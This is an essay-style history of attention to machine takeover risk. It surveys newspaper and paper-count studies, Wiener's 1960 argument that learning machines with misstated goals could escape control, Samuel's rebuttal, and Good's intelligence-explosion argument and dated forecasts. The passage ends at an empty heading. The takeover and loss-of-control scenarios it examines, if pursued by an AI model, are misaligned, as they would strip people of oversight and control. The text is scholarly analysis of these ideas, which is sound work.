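# Public and academic attention to machine takeover risk, from the 1950s to 2026

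## What counts as a wave of attention, and how it is measured

Machine takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems have taken decisive control of human affairs from people. Scientists have warned of it since the early years of electronic computing, and public and academic interest in their warnings has risen and faded several times, from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's writings in the 1950s to the resignations at AI companies in September 2026. The fear is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, quoted at length in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), predicted that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world" and urged his readers to destroy them all.

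Most arguments about takeover involve superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Human-level AI is a lower bar, a system that can do roughly the full range of an adult human's intellectual work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Takeover and existential risk overlap, but people might live on for a long time under machines that made all the important decisions, and a terrorist might use an AI system to cause extinction without the system controlling anything. A newspaper article about "extinction" and another about "loss of control" may therefore describe the same worry or two different ones, and anyone who counts articles has to decide how to treat them.

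A wave of attention is a period of months or years in which takeover risk gets clearly more public or academic attention than before and after. A lull is the stretch of lower attention between two waves. "Clearly" leaves room for judgement, and there is no agreed threshold. (The economist Anthony Downs gave the general pattern a name in 1972, the issue-attention cycle.)

Press and academic attention to takeover also don't always rise together. Newspapers can cover it heavily in a year when hardly any researchers work on it, and a research literature can grow without any press coverage. Coverage also differs from belief that the risk is real, since a column that ridicules the idea still counts as coverage. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the link between coverage and belief on 10,800 people. Headlines about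 existential risk made readers more concerned about it, but they still worried more about immediate harms such as biased algorithms.

Belief is also the worst documented of these. Our World in Data, a research publisher, notes that long-run comparable opinion data on AI are rare because most surveys capture a single moment. One of the few repeated surveys, by the polling firm YouGov, asks Americans whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, but the question doesn't cover takeover. For the early decades, there is little beyond one 1972 poll of experts. Coverage is easier to count, so most studies measure that instead.

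### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft collected everything the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and mid-2016, more than 3 million articles. They split the articles into paragraphs and kept those containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left just over 8,000. Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, independently rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how far it concerned AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked yes or no for each item on a list of hopes and concerns. The list included "loss of control", with Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, as an example.

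Fast and Horvitz turned this into a yearly figure by discarding the paragraphs that raters found irrelevant, grouping the rest back into articles, and dividing the number of those articles by the total the newspaper printed that year. By this measure, AI coverage fell with the AI winter that began in 1987, when funding and interest in AI research declined. It reached its low in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz say the cause of the rise is unclear, but note that it followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where computer scientists had debated limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds increased after 2009.

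The share of AI articles mentioning loss of control, the study's result relevant to takeover, more than tripled between the 1980s and the study's last years. AI articles also became more common, so the number expressing this fear very likely grew by even more. The share can mislead when it falls, because editors may be publishing more about takeover than ever before while their coverage of other AI topics, such as chatbots and stock prices, grows faster.

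The threefold rise rests on little data. The raters found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, so a handful of articles can change the trend. The standard for a mention was also low, since only one of three raters had to label the paragraph. Fast and Horvitz tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, by reading the labelled paragraphs themselves. With one vote required, 81% of the labelled paragraphs expressed the concern. Requiring two votes raised this to 100% but missed 41% of the genuine cases, and requiring all three missed 82%. They kept the one-vote rule because mentions were so sparse, which is defensible. But they checked only military uses, and loss of control is a vaguer idea, so its error rate may be higher. Even at the rate found for military uses, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be false.

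The label is also loose, so the curve includes some material that isn't about machine takeover. One article that Fast and Horvitz quote under it, from 2009, is about control over computer systems doing everything "from waging war to chatting with customers on the phone". Losing control of a customer phone system would not amount to takeover. The curve also misses some paragraphs that plainly describe takeover, because they were counted under a separate label for a harmful "singularity" in which machines replace or kill humans.

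Some outside evidence supports the direction of the newspaper trend. Fast and Horvitz trained a classifier on their newspaper labels and ran it over every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The share of posts expressing fear of losing control followed a similar path, though the classifier learned from the same raters and so inherits their mistakes. It seems safe to believe that the fear became more common in print after 2009, but the exact multiple is much less reliable.

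No comparable measure exists for the 1950s to the 1970s. The newspaper's full text was available only from 1986, so for the previous thirty years Fast and Horvitz had to use abstracts, which are short descriptions of each article. Only 40 abstracts mention AI, the first in 1977. Another 247 mention robots, but "robot" usually meant a guided missile in the 1950s and often meant a spacecraft in the next two decades. Low counts don't show that nobody was discussing the subject, because a search for "artificial intelligence" can miss other terms, such as the mathematician I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine". Attention in those decades has to be judged from other evidence, such as where a warning appeared and who responded to it.

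### Counting after 2016

The Fast and Horvitz series ends shortly before AI news coverage increased sharply. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which draws on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, still describes the large-scale study of talk about AI as "relatively small". The past decade is covered by separate series with different start dates and definitions.

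A finance paper, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026), provides a long newspaper series. It counts *Wall Street Journal* articles that contain at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 words for risk or uncertainty. Their share of the newspaper's coverage rose about twenty-five-fold, from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with an especially sharp increase after 2022. But the filter doesn't require the risk to come from AI, so it would catch a report on a chipmaker's AI plans that also mentions fears of inflation. Shen sorted the articles into 18 topics and read the 20 most typical in each. In four of the topics, at most three of the 20 discussed a harm from AI.

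Shen then matched the remaining topics to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts the dangers of AI into seven domains. The domain for failures of system safety, which includes loss of control, received a weight of zero. The *Journal* did print such stories, and the sample includes one headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". Presumably they were too few, or too scattered among other subjects, to affect the vocabulary of a whole topic. A series that measures attention to "AI risk" can therefore rise steeply while including very little coverage of takeover.

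Two larger databases cover generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) collected 293,729 mainstream news articles from January 2022 to July 2025 and found peaks in January 2023 (after the launch of ChatGPT), May 2023 and early 2024. These peaks help to date the excitement about the technology, though fear is only one part of it. *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026) covers 1.1 million articles on generative AI and its governance from November 2022 to June 2026, and uses keywords and a language model to detect six ways of framing the subject.

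The "risk and safety" frame combines existential concerns with every other kind of harm. It peaks in October 2023, just before the first international summit on AI safety, and stays well below that level throughout 2025 and the first half of 2026. It barely rises in May and June 2023, when a public statement by AI scientists about extinction was in the news, so it is a poor measure of attention to takeover, whatever its size. The series also ends three months before the resignations of September 2026.

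A few researchers have studied which dangers appear in the news, including Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from the Hertie School, a co-author's university, they found that AI news surged in 2023, that 46% of the articles on generative AI were negative, and that positive coverage was declining. Coverage had apparently become more negative than when Fast and Horvitz measured it, although the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Gilardi and colleagues also distinguish four narratives. The first is that AI systems could escape human control, the second that development should speed up because the benefits outweigh the dangers, the third that present harms such as deepfakes should come first, and the fourth that present and existential dangers should be governed together. The summary doesn't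 give any narrative's share of coverage, so it can't be used to tell whether the first was becoming more common.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, gathered online news published between January 2022 and October 2024 from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to identify the harms each article described and sort them into the seven MIT domains. Among the articles that reported any harm, 25% to 45%, depending on the country, covered social, economic or environmental damage, and 31% to 39% covered deliberate misuse. The share covering system safety was 21% in Israel, 20% in the United States, and lower elsewhere.

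Even that overstates coverage of takeover. In left-leaning American outlets, stories in this domain tended to be about unreliable software, such as chatbots with guardrails that users can easily break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control. Because of paywalls and dead links, Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles on their list. Their sample therefore reflects free online news, whereas Fast and Horvitz studied a single subscription newspaper, as did Shen.

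Internet searches may reflect public attention more directly. But Google Trends, the usual source, publishes relative volumes rather than counts, so *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) compared ChatGPT with Taylor Swift to give a sense of scale. The data can also change in ways that are hard to explain. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and returned to their old trend the next day. One commenter wondered whether a European Union consultation was the cause, but it opened a day after the jump and lasted only six weeks. Such abrupt changes look more like an artefact of the data than a shift in public interest, though this is also a guess. Anyone using only search data might well have counted the jump as a wave of attention.

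### Counting papers

Counts of AI safety papers are an imprecise measure of academic attention to takeover risk, because the field studies how to prevent many kinds of harm from AI systems, and takeover is only one of them. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimated that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022. That total includes clusters of articles on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Annual output grew by 315% over those years but still made up only about 2% of AI research. ETO's follow-up, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found an especially big jump in 2023.

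Other counts are narrower. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, another LessWrong post, covers the three main machine learning conferences, where the number of safety papers grew more than a hundredfold from 2019 to 2026 and their share of all accepted papers grew more than twenty-five-fold. The largest group of these papers is about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which researchers may pursue without thinking about takeover. Jascha Bareis and colleagues searched two large academic databases for peer-reviewed work on existential risk from AI. Their review, described in Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), examines 81 papers and finds a fragmented discussion full of bold claims with little support. The review covers only a selection of papers, and much writing on takeover is never published in a journal. Still, counts ranging from 81 to 30,000 can be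 used to support almost any claim about how seriously academics take the subject.

Paper counts also lag. The version of ETO's almanac that followed its 2023 figures ends with 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Research takes time to do and publish, so a rise in papers may reflect headlines from a year or two earlier, and the number of papers can grow rapidly while press coverage is low.

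### Histories by participants

Where no data series exist, people rely on written histories, many of them by people who work on reducing the risk. One example is Luke Muehlhauser's timeline, the source of the Butler quotation above. He compiled it while running the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to the dangers of superintelligence. The timeline is useful research, and its stated aim is only to show that the ideas developed gradually among many people rather than coming from a few great men.

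But the timeline describes older works in the vocabulary of 2012. It labels a 1947 novelette about over-obedient robots a case of "perverse instantiation" and a 1977 novel about a computer worm a case of the "treacherous turn". Both terms come from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that had not yet come out. The timeline also includes only new ideas, so it leaves out *The Terminator*, which probably did more than any essay to put takeover in the public mind. It traces the ancestry of ideas, so it can't serve as a record of who was paying attention.

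The people who measure attention have sometimes taken part in the debate themselves. Horvitz had co-chaired the study behind the Asilomar meeting, and he and Fast drew on it for their list of hopes and concerns.

One reader of the timeline complained that it was a "cherry picked set" that left out the sceptics. Muehlhauser replied by asking who had criticised such ideas before 1993. The IBM engineer Arthur Samuel had done so in 1960, in answer to Norbert Wiener, but the timeline has no entry for either man.

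## Norbert Wiener's warnings and Arthur Samuel's reply, 1949 to 1964

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing, who had developed the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, gave two BBC radio talks about thinking machines. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), for the Manchester discussion programme *The '51 Society*, he argued that such machines would soon surpass human abilities. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

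He was less blunt in the other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), which aired on 15 May. If a machine could think more intelligently than people, he asked, "then where should we be?" People might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but they would still feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede humanity, which he said worried nobody because the animals had not been getting much cleverer. He considered the danger from machines closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

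The talk was one of five on computers that the BBC broadcast that spring on the Third Programme, its highbrow station. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, puts the audience for a typical programme on the station at about 90,000, and found only one review of Turing's talk. The reviewer, Martin Armstrong, disliked the idea of a thinking machine, "not, however, because it frightens me", but because he thought it a misuse of words.

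The series also included an early version of the dispute that Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel had nine years later. In the nineteenth century Ada Lovelace had written that a planned mechanical computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The physicist Douglas Hartree, who opened the series, agreed with her. Turing replied that a machine does only what people order, but that people can give an order without knowing what will result. He didn't campaign on the subject, and he died in 1954.

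### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener campaigned to warn people about machines. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, with his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. In 1949 the *New York Times* asked him to describe the coming machine age. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) reports that the Sunday editor asked for a rewrite, then asked for the first draft again in order to merge the two. Wiener was travelling in Mexico by then and gave up. Neither version was published, and a researcher found the second in the MIT archives in December 2012.

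The unpublished draft already contained Wiener's main idea, that machines would do what people asked them to do and "not what we ought to ask them to do". He added that if machines could learn from experience, every bit of independence people gave them would be "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

Wiener set the argument out fully in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959. The association's journal, *Science*, printed it on 6 May 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the popular belief that only what someone has put into a machine can come out of it. People concluded from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and that Butler's prediction of machine rule was therefore silly. Wiener's evidence against them was a program that played checkers.

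Samuel had written the program at IBM. A simple game-playing machine scores each legal move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine also periodically reviews its past games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this the machine could clearly beat its programmer. He concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

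That is too strong, because although Samuel lost to the program at checkers, he could stop it whenever he liked, and all it could do was choose moves on a board. The example does show that a programmer may be unable to predict either the program's moves or the weights it uses to choose them, which answers people who thought a machine could never surprise its maker.

Wiener then argued that even if people can eventually understand any machine, a fast one may finish its task long before they do, making their criticism useless. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. An operator with a working off switch can be just as helpless, since "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Turing had mentioned cutting the power at strategic moments, but this would work only if people recognised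 those moments.

Speed is dangerous mainly when the machine has the wrong goal, and here Wiener borrowed from folk tales. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water, doesn't know how to stop it, and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's industrial version was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. (It is a better example of a badly chosen goal than of speed, as an owner with six months to spare could have looked in the warehouse.)

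Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The machines would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival for "a nominal victory on points". More generally, he advised people using a machine that acts too fast for anyone to interfere to make sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire".

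None of this requires a hostile machine, or even a very clever one. Wiener expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level of thinking for a long time. In the same article, he also made an argument about slavery, which he didn't separate from the rest. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters, and that as machines improved, the catastrophe Butler foresaw would come nearer in the same way. Greek slaves had wishes of their own, though, and Wiener didn't explain why a machine would have any.

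### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine doesn't work by magic, has no will, and unless it malfunctions, produces nothing that hasn't been put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are those "of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions derived from them by the programmer's rules. He said that anyone who disagreed had to believe either that magic was real or that human will was an illusion.

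This is a fair answer to the slavery argument, but it doesn't address the bottle factory. The factory has no will. It carries out only the owner's intention, exactly as specified in advance, and the bottles pile up because the owner specified it badly. Wiener had made this point himself in a 1952 paper, where he wrote that the machine's dangers were not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The quotation is taken from Samuel's later comments on that paper, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981). Samuel took it as a sign of how relaxed Wiener had once been about computers, and didn't remark that it also answered his own 1960 reply.

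Samuel also conceded a good deal by allowing for "subsidiary intentions", since a program given one goal may arrive at intermediate steps that its programmer never wrote down and might have forbidden. Every weight in the checkers program followed from rules that Samuel wrote, but he didn't know what the weights would be until the machine had computed them. If nobody could foresee a harmful result, tracing it back to the programmer afterwards does little to prevent an accident.

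Samuel gave a better objection to the business magazine *Fortune* four years later. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports his view that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine will have. On this view, people could build cleverer machines only by understanding thinking better, which would also make them better able to control the machines. If that were so, the gap that worried Wiener would never open. The two men disagreed about whether people can make a machine more capable without a matching gain in their own understanding of it.

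Samuel's own program was awkward evidence for his side. He told Burck that it beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. He meant this to reassure, since the program used no knowledge that a person couldn't have. But a person who would need years to check the program's analysis could not supervise it as it ran.

Samuel allowed for one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that learned by adjusting its own connections and might act independently of people. He thought anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported him by estimating that the parts alone would cost more than $1 quintillion, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. But the article's own figures of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections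 each give a total of roughly $10 billion, a hundred million times less. Wiener was closer to the truth on this point, because today's AI systems, though not copies of the brain, do learn by adjusting the connections in a network, and their builders understand only part of how they work.

### Who was listening

Newspapers covered both men. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new* reproduces several clippings, including one headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil" and a 1960 story in which IBM experts assured readers that electronic brains were no threat to man's world. The article comes from Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old scares about technology. The clippings are evidence that there was coverage, but not of how much.

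The best contemporary account of how interest rose and fell comes from Paul Armer, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He wrote in the early 1960s that debate about intelligent machines had faded in the early and mid-1950s and then returned stronger than before. Some coverage continued during the lull. In February 1955, for example, the magazine now called *Science News* ran an item titled *Machines Shown That Can Outwit Man*. British radio shows no clear lull. Jones counts 24 BBC broadcasts on computers and related subjects between 1946 and the end of 1956, most of them after 1950, and Wiener was among the speakers.

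By 1964 the subject had reached large American magazines. On 24 February *U.S. News & World Report* published an interview with Wiener, *Machines Smarter Than Men?* The first question was whether computers would someday get the upper hand. "There is, definitely, that danger," he replied, if people didn't take a realistic attitude. He blamed intellectual laziness and the worship of gadgets. If people let machines become smarter than they were, he said, "that will be suicide". He called robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people got into the habit of leaving everything to "Tin Mike". He said machines would certainly not learn more than people for a long time, if ever.

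So the takeover that Wiener feared in his last months was mostly one in which people handed machines decisions they should have kept. The magazine also asked Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT, about halting computer technology "before it is too late". Fano thought this was as hopeless as stopping a river on its way to the sea, though one could build dams to control the flow.

Burck's article followed in October. He sorted the public's fears into mass unemployment, machines so intelligent that people would sink to a humiliating role, and people giving up important decisions to computers. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky of MIT, who were among the researchers expecting the most from computers, looked forward to more capable machines. Simon was sticking to his 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Minsky expected computers to be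 smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. The warnings came instead from people who thought computers were too limited for the work they might be given. The psychologist Ulric Neisser said that machine intelligence was "shallowly motivated", which was harmless in technical work but dangerous in military or moral decisions. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, writing in *Science*, worried that military computers would react before the people nominally in charge had time to judge.

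Burck called the warnings one-sided, but he also wrote that only fools would ignore them. He reassured readers that any company that handed its judgement over to a machine would lose out to its competitors. That holds only while the company's own judgement is better than the machine's, and it doesn't apply to the people who command nuclear weapons, because they don't compete in a market.

### Robots that would take over tasks

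Far more people were worried about their jobs, and Wiener had contributed a lot to that worry. He predicted in *Cybernetics* that the new machines would devalue the human brain as the steam shovel had devalued the labourer's arm, leaving the average person with nothing to sell that anyone would want to buy. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints the passage.

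On 13 August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the car workers' union, after a large corporation had asked his advice on automatic control machinery. In his *Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949) he explained that he had refused because the technology would lead to a "factory without employees" and disastrous unemployment. He guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war created a sudden shortage of workers. He suggested that the union make the machines itself and keep the profits for labour. He said he would also support suppressing the ideas completely if Reuther preferred that.

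Newspapers first picked up Wiener's warnings about the economy. A *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* report of 18 August 1950, reprinted by the blog Afflictor, began, "If Russia doesn't ruin us the robots will." The report was about robot factories and a slump that would make the 1930s look like a joke, although its opening could be mistaken for a prediction of machine takeover. Its subheading was "Will Take Over Tasks". Anyone searching old newspapers for robots "taking over" will find many similar stories.

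In 1964, the debate about automation and jobs was still larger than the one about machine takeover. That year 34 American intellectuals, including the chemist Linus Pauling, signed a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*, mainly about automation and unemployment. The magazine Modern Age reported that more than 500 newspapers and magazines had discussed it within about a year. There is no record of any work on machine takeover receiving nearly as much coverage.

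Wiener saw the two dangers as related. He told Reuther that workers who compete with slave labour must accept the conditions of slaves, whether the slaves are human or mechanical. In 1949 he was warning that mechanical slaves threatened workers because they were cheap. By 1960 he also thought they threatened their masters, because they were clever. However, he took a plan to an organisation only on the question of jobs. The *Science* article closes by urging scientists to use their imagination about where new powers may lead, but proposes no specific action.

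### After Wiener's death

Wiener died on 18 March 1964, about three weeks after the *U.S. News* interview. His last book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, came out that year, and according to The Marginalian (2019) it won a National Book Award the following year. In it, Wiener asks whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature, one he could lose, as God does with the Devil in the Book of Job. Wiener cited Samuel's checkers program as proof that a human creator can. He described the program a little more cautiously than he had in 1960, as a machine that "learns, or at least appears to learn".

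Decades after Wiener's death, a LessWrong contributor was struck by how much of his argument about misstated goals overlapped with the forum's own discussions of AI risk (*Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*). But Wiener's warnings produced no organisation, research programme or dedicated funding. He had told people to make sure of the purpose they put into a machine, and nobody worked on how to do that as a technical problem. His death also left no famous scientist who kept returning to the subject in public. The next important argument, I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", started from machines that design better machines, so it depended on the superhuman ability that Wiener had thought a long way off.

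Samuel, who lived until 1990, had declared in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In his 1981 comments he wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and called it an irony of fate that Wiener hadn't lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified". Samuel had a case about jobs, since the ten to twenty years that Wiener gave Reuther had run out by 1969 and the fully automatic factory still didn't exist in 1981. Wiener's warning about goals had no date, and hardly any computer in 1981 was independent enough to test it.

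## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, 1959 to 1998

On 17 December 1958, a year before Wiener's lecture in Chicago, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave a talk at an IBM research laboratory in New York State. IBM, where Arthur Samuel worked, had hired Good for a few weeks to assess the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Good had worked under Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he produced more than half the theory for using Colossus, the electronic machine used there against German ciphers.

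IBM printed the talk in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Nearly all of it is about neurons and how a machine might imitate them. On the last page of text, Good wrote that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could start designing a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought this might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", so the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Wiener gave much the same advice a year later, but neither man explained how to give machines such an aim.

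Good did have one practical suggestion. He thought that no artificial brain would be much use until it came near a "critical size", and that the world would therefore pass very quickly from having no good machine to having a great many. Simulating intelligence on ordinary computers was valuable because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. (The mathematician John von Neumann had used the phrase "critical size" in 1949 for the level of complexity above which machines could build machines more complex than themselves.)

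### The argument and its premises

The version of the argument people quote today is one short paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a monograph in the series *Advances in Computers*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make.

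The first step is fairly solid. If the first machine is the best that people can build, a much better designer should be able to improve on it. The same reasoning applies to later machines, but it doesn't show how large each improvement will be. Suppose a single number can measure a machine's ability. If every generation is 10% better than the last, the twenty-fifth redesign is more than ten times as capable as the original. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% above the original. By writing "unquestionably", Good implicitly assumed something closer to the first case, in which the returns to design effort don't shrink too fast.

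The argument also depends on each generation arriving quickly. A machine might work out a new design in an afternoon, but someone still has to make the parts, assemble them and test the result. If that takes two years, each generation will take at least two years, however clever the designer. Good knew that hardware mattered. In one science fiction story a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job, and he replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". He didn't discuss how long the equipment would take to make.

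Good's definition has a smaller gap. It compares the machine with any one man, but computers are developed by large organisations of specialists. A machine could outperform each specialist and still design computers more slowly than all of them together. Many copies of the machine would probably close this gap, and Good expected there to be many.

Good gave more thought to how people would come to build the first ultraintelligent machine. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost".

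That figure is a guess, although he had given a kind of reason for it in a 1962 article, quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), a review of past AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy Project. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors were human for only about a million of them. Good inferred that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a baby would then cost many times more, and one like the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. This assumes that engineers can do cheaply whatever evolution did quickly. But Good himself had called evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" in 1959, which makes the time it took a poor guide to engineering costs.

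Good also wrote in 1959 that it might be possible to copy the structure of the brain "without understanding it". This answered an objection that Samuel later gave *Fortune*, that people can't make a machine intelligent without first understanding intelligence. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, much as a child does. His prediction has held up well, since developers train today's leading neural networks partly by reinforcement.

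Good's sentence about the last invention ends with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary maker James Barrat notes that people who quote the passage often leave this out, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*. The condition is also close to circular, because people would have to ask an uncontrolled machine how to control it and would need some reason to trust the answer. Good made a similar proposal in 1982, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints. He wrote that philosophers had failed to settle their problems in 2,500 years, so one approach to designing an ethical machine might be to build an ultraintelligent one first and ask it to solve those problems.

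### A monograph about the brain

The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value fills about four of the fifty-odd pages of Good's 1965 monograph. Most of the rest is about how the brain stores memories and meanings, which Good explained with a "subassembly theory" he adapted from an idea of the psychologist Donald Hebb. In a December 1993 interview with the statistician David Banks, published as *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996), Good said that the Perceptron and Hebb's 1949 book had provoked him to write the monograph. His summary of it covered neural networks and the tiny radio transmitters that might connect artificial neurons, but not the intelligence explosion.

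The monograph opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine," which is even further from a warning. Good barely defended this claim. He said that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve problems "created by microbes and men" as well as the new ones it caused. Barrat connects the sentence with the Cold War and with Good's wartime experience of machines that helped defeat Germany. That seems plausible, and Good later described the sentence as words from the Cold War.

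Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", £100 million, to build it. On these figures, even one chance in a hundred million of success would justify the spending. But he also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. If a loss of the same size is just as likely as the gain, the two cancel out and the spending is not justified.

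### Forecasts that moved

Good was unusually willing to give dates. The table shows his forecasts with the ranges worked out.

| Written | Forecast | In calendar years or dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | The explosion in 1978, at a cost of 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars | About $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion |
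| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not", within the twentieth century | By 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, ± 10 years | 1984 to 2004 |

The first forecast applied only if people built the brain within a hundred years, which Good thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. He therefore allowed a substantial chance, perhaps almost even, that it would take longer. The forecasts also cover different things, since a useful artificial brain could be less capable than an ultraintelligent machine.

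Good's forecasts still turned out poorly. In 1959 the middle of his range for the machine's arrival was 1979, 20 years away. By 1970 it was 1994, 24 years away. His last range ended in 2004, five years before he died. His cost estimates are harder to compare. The 1965 monograph gives a figure of $100 billion, a thousand times the 1959 figure, but that is the price of simulating every neuron at $10 each.

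Good's argument is about what happens after the first ultraintelligent machine arrives, not when it arrives, so none of this refutes it. But this does matter for his judgement of how hard the first machine would be to build, and his "double the cost" estimate rests on that judgement.

### An association nobody started

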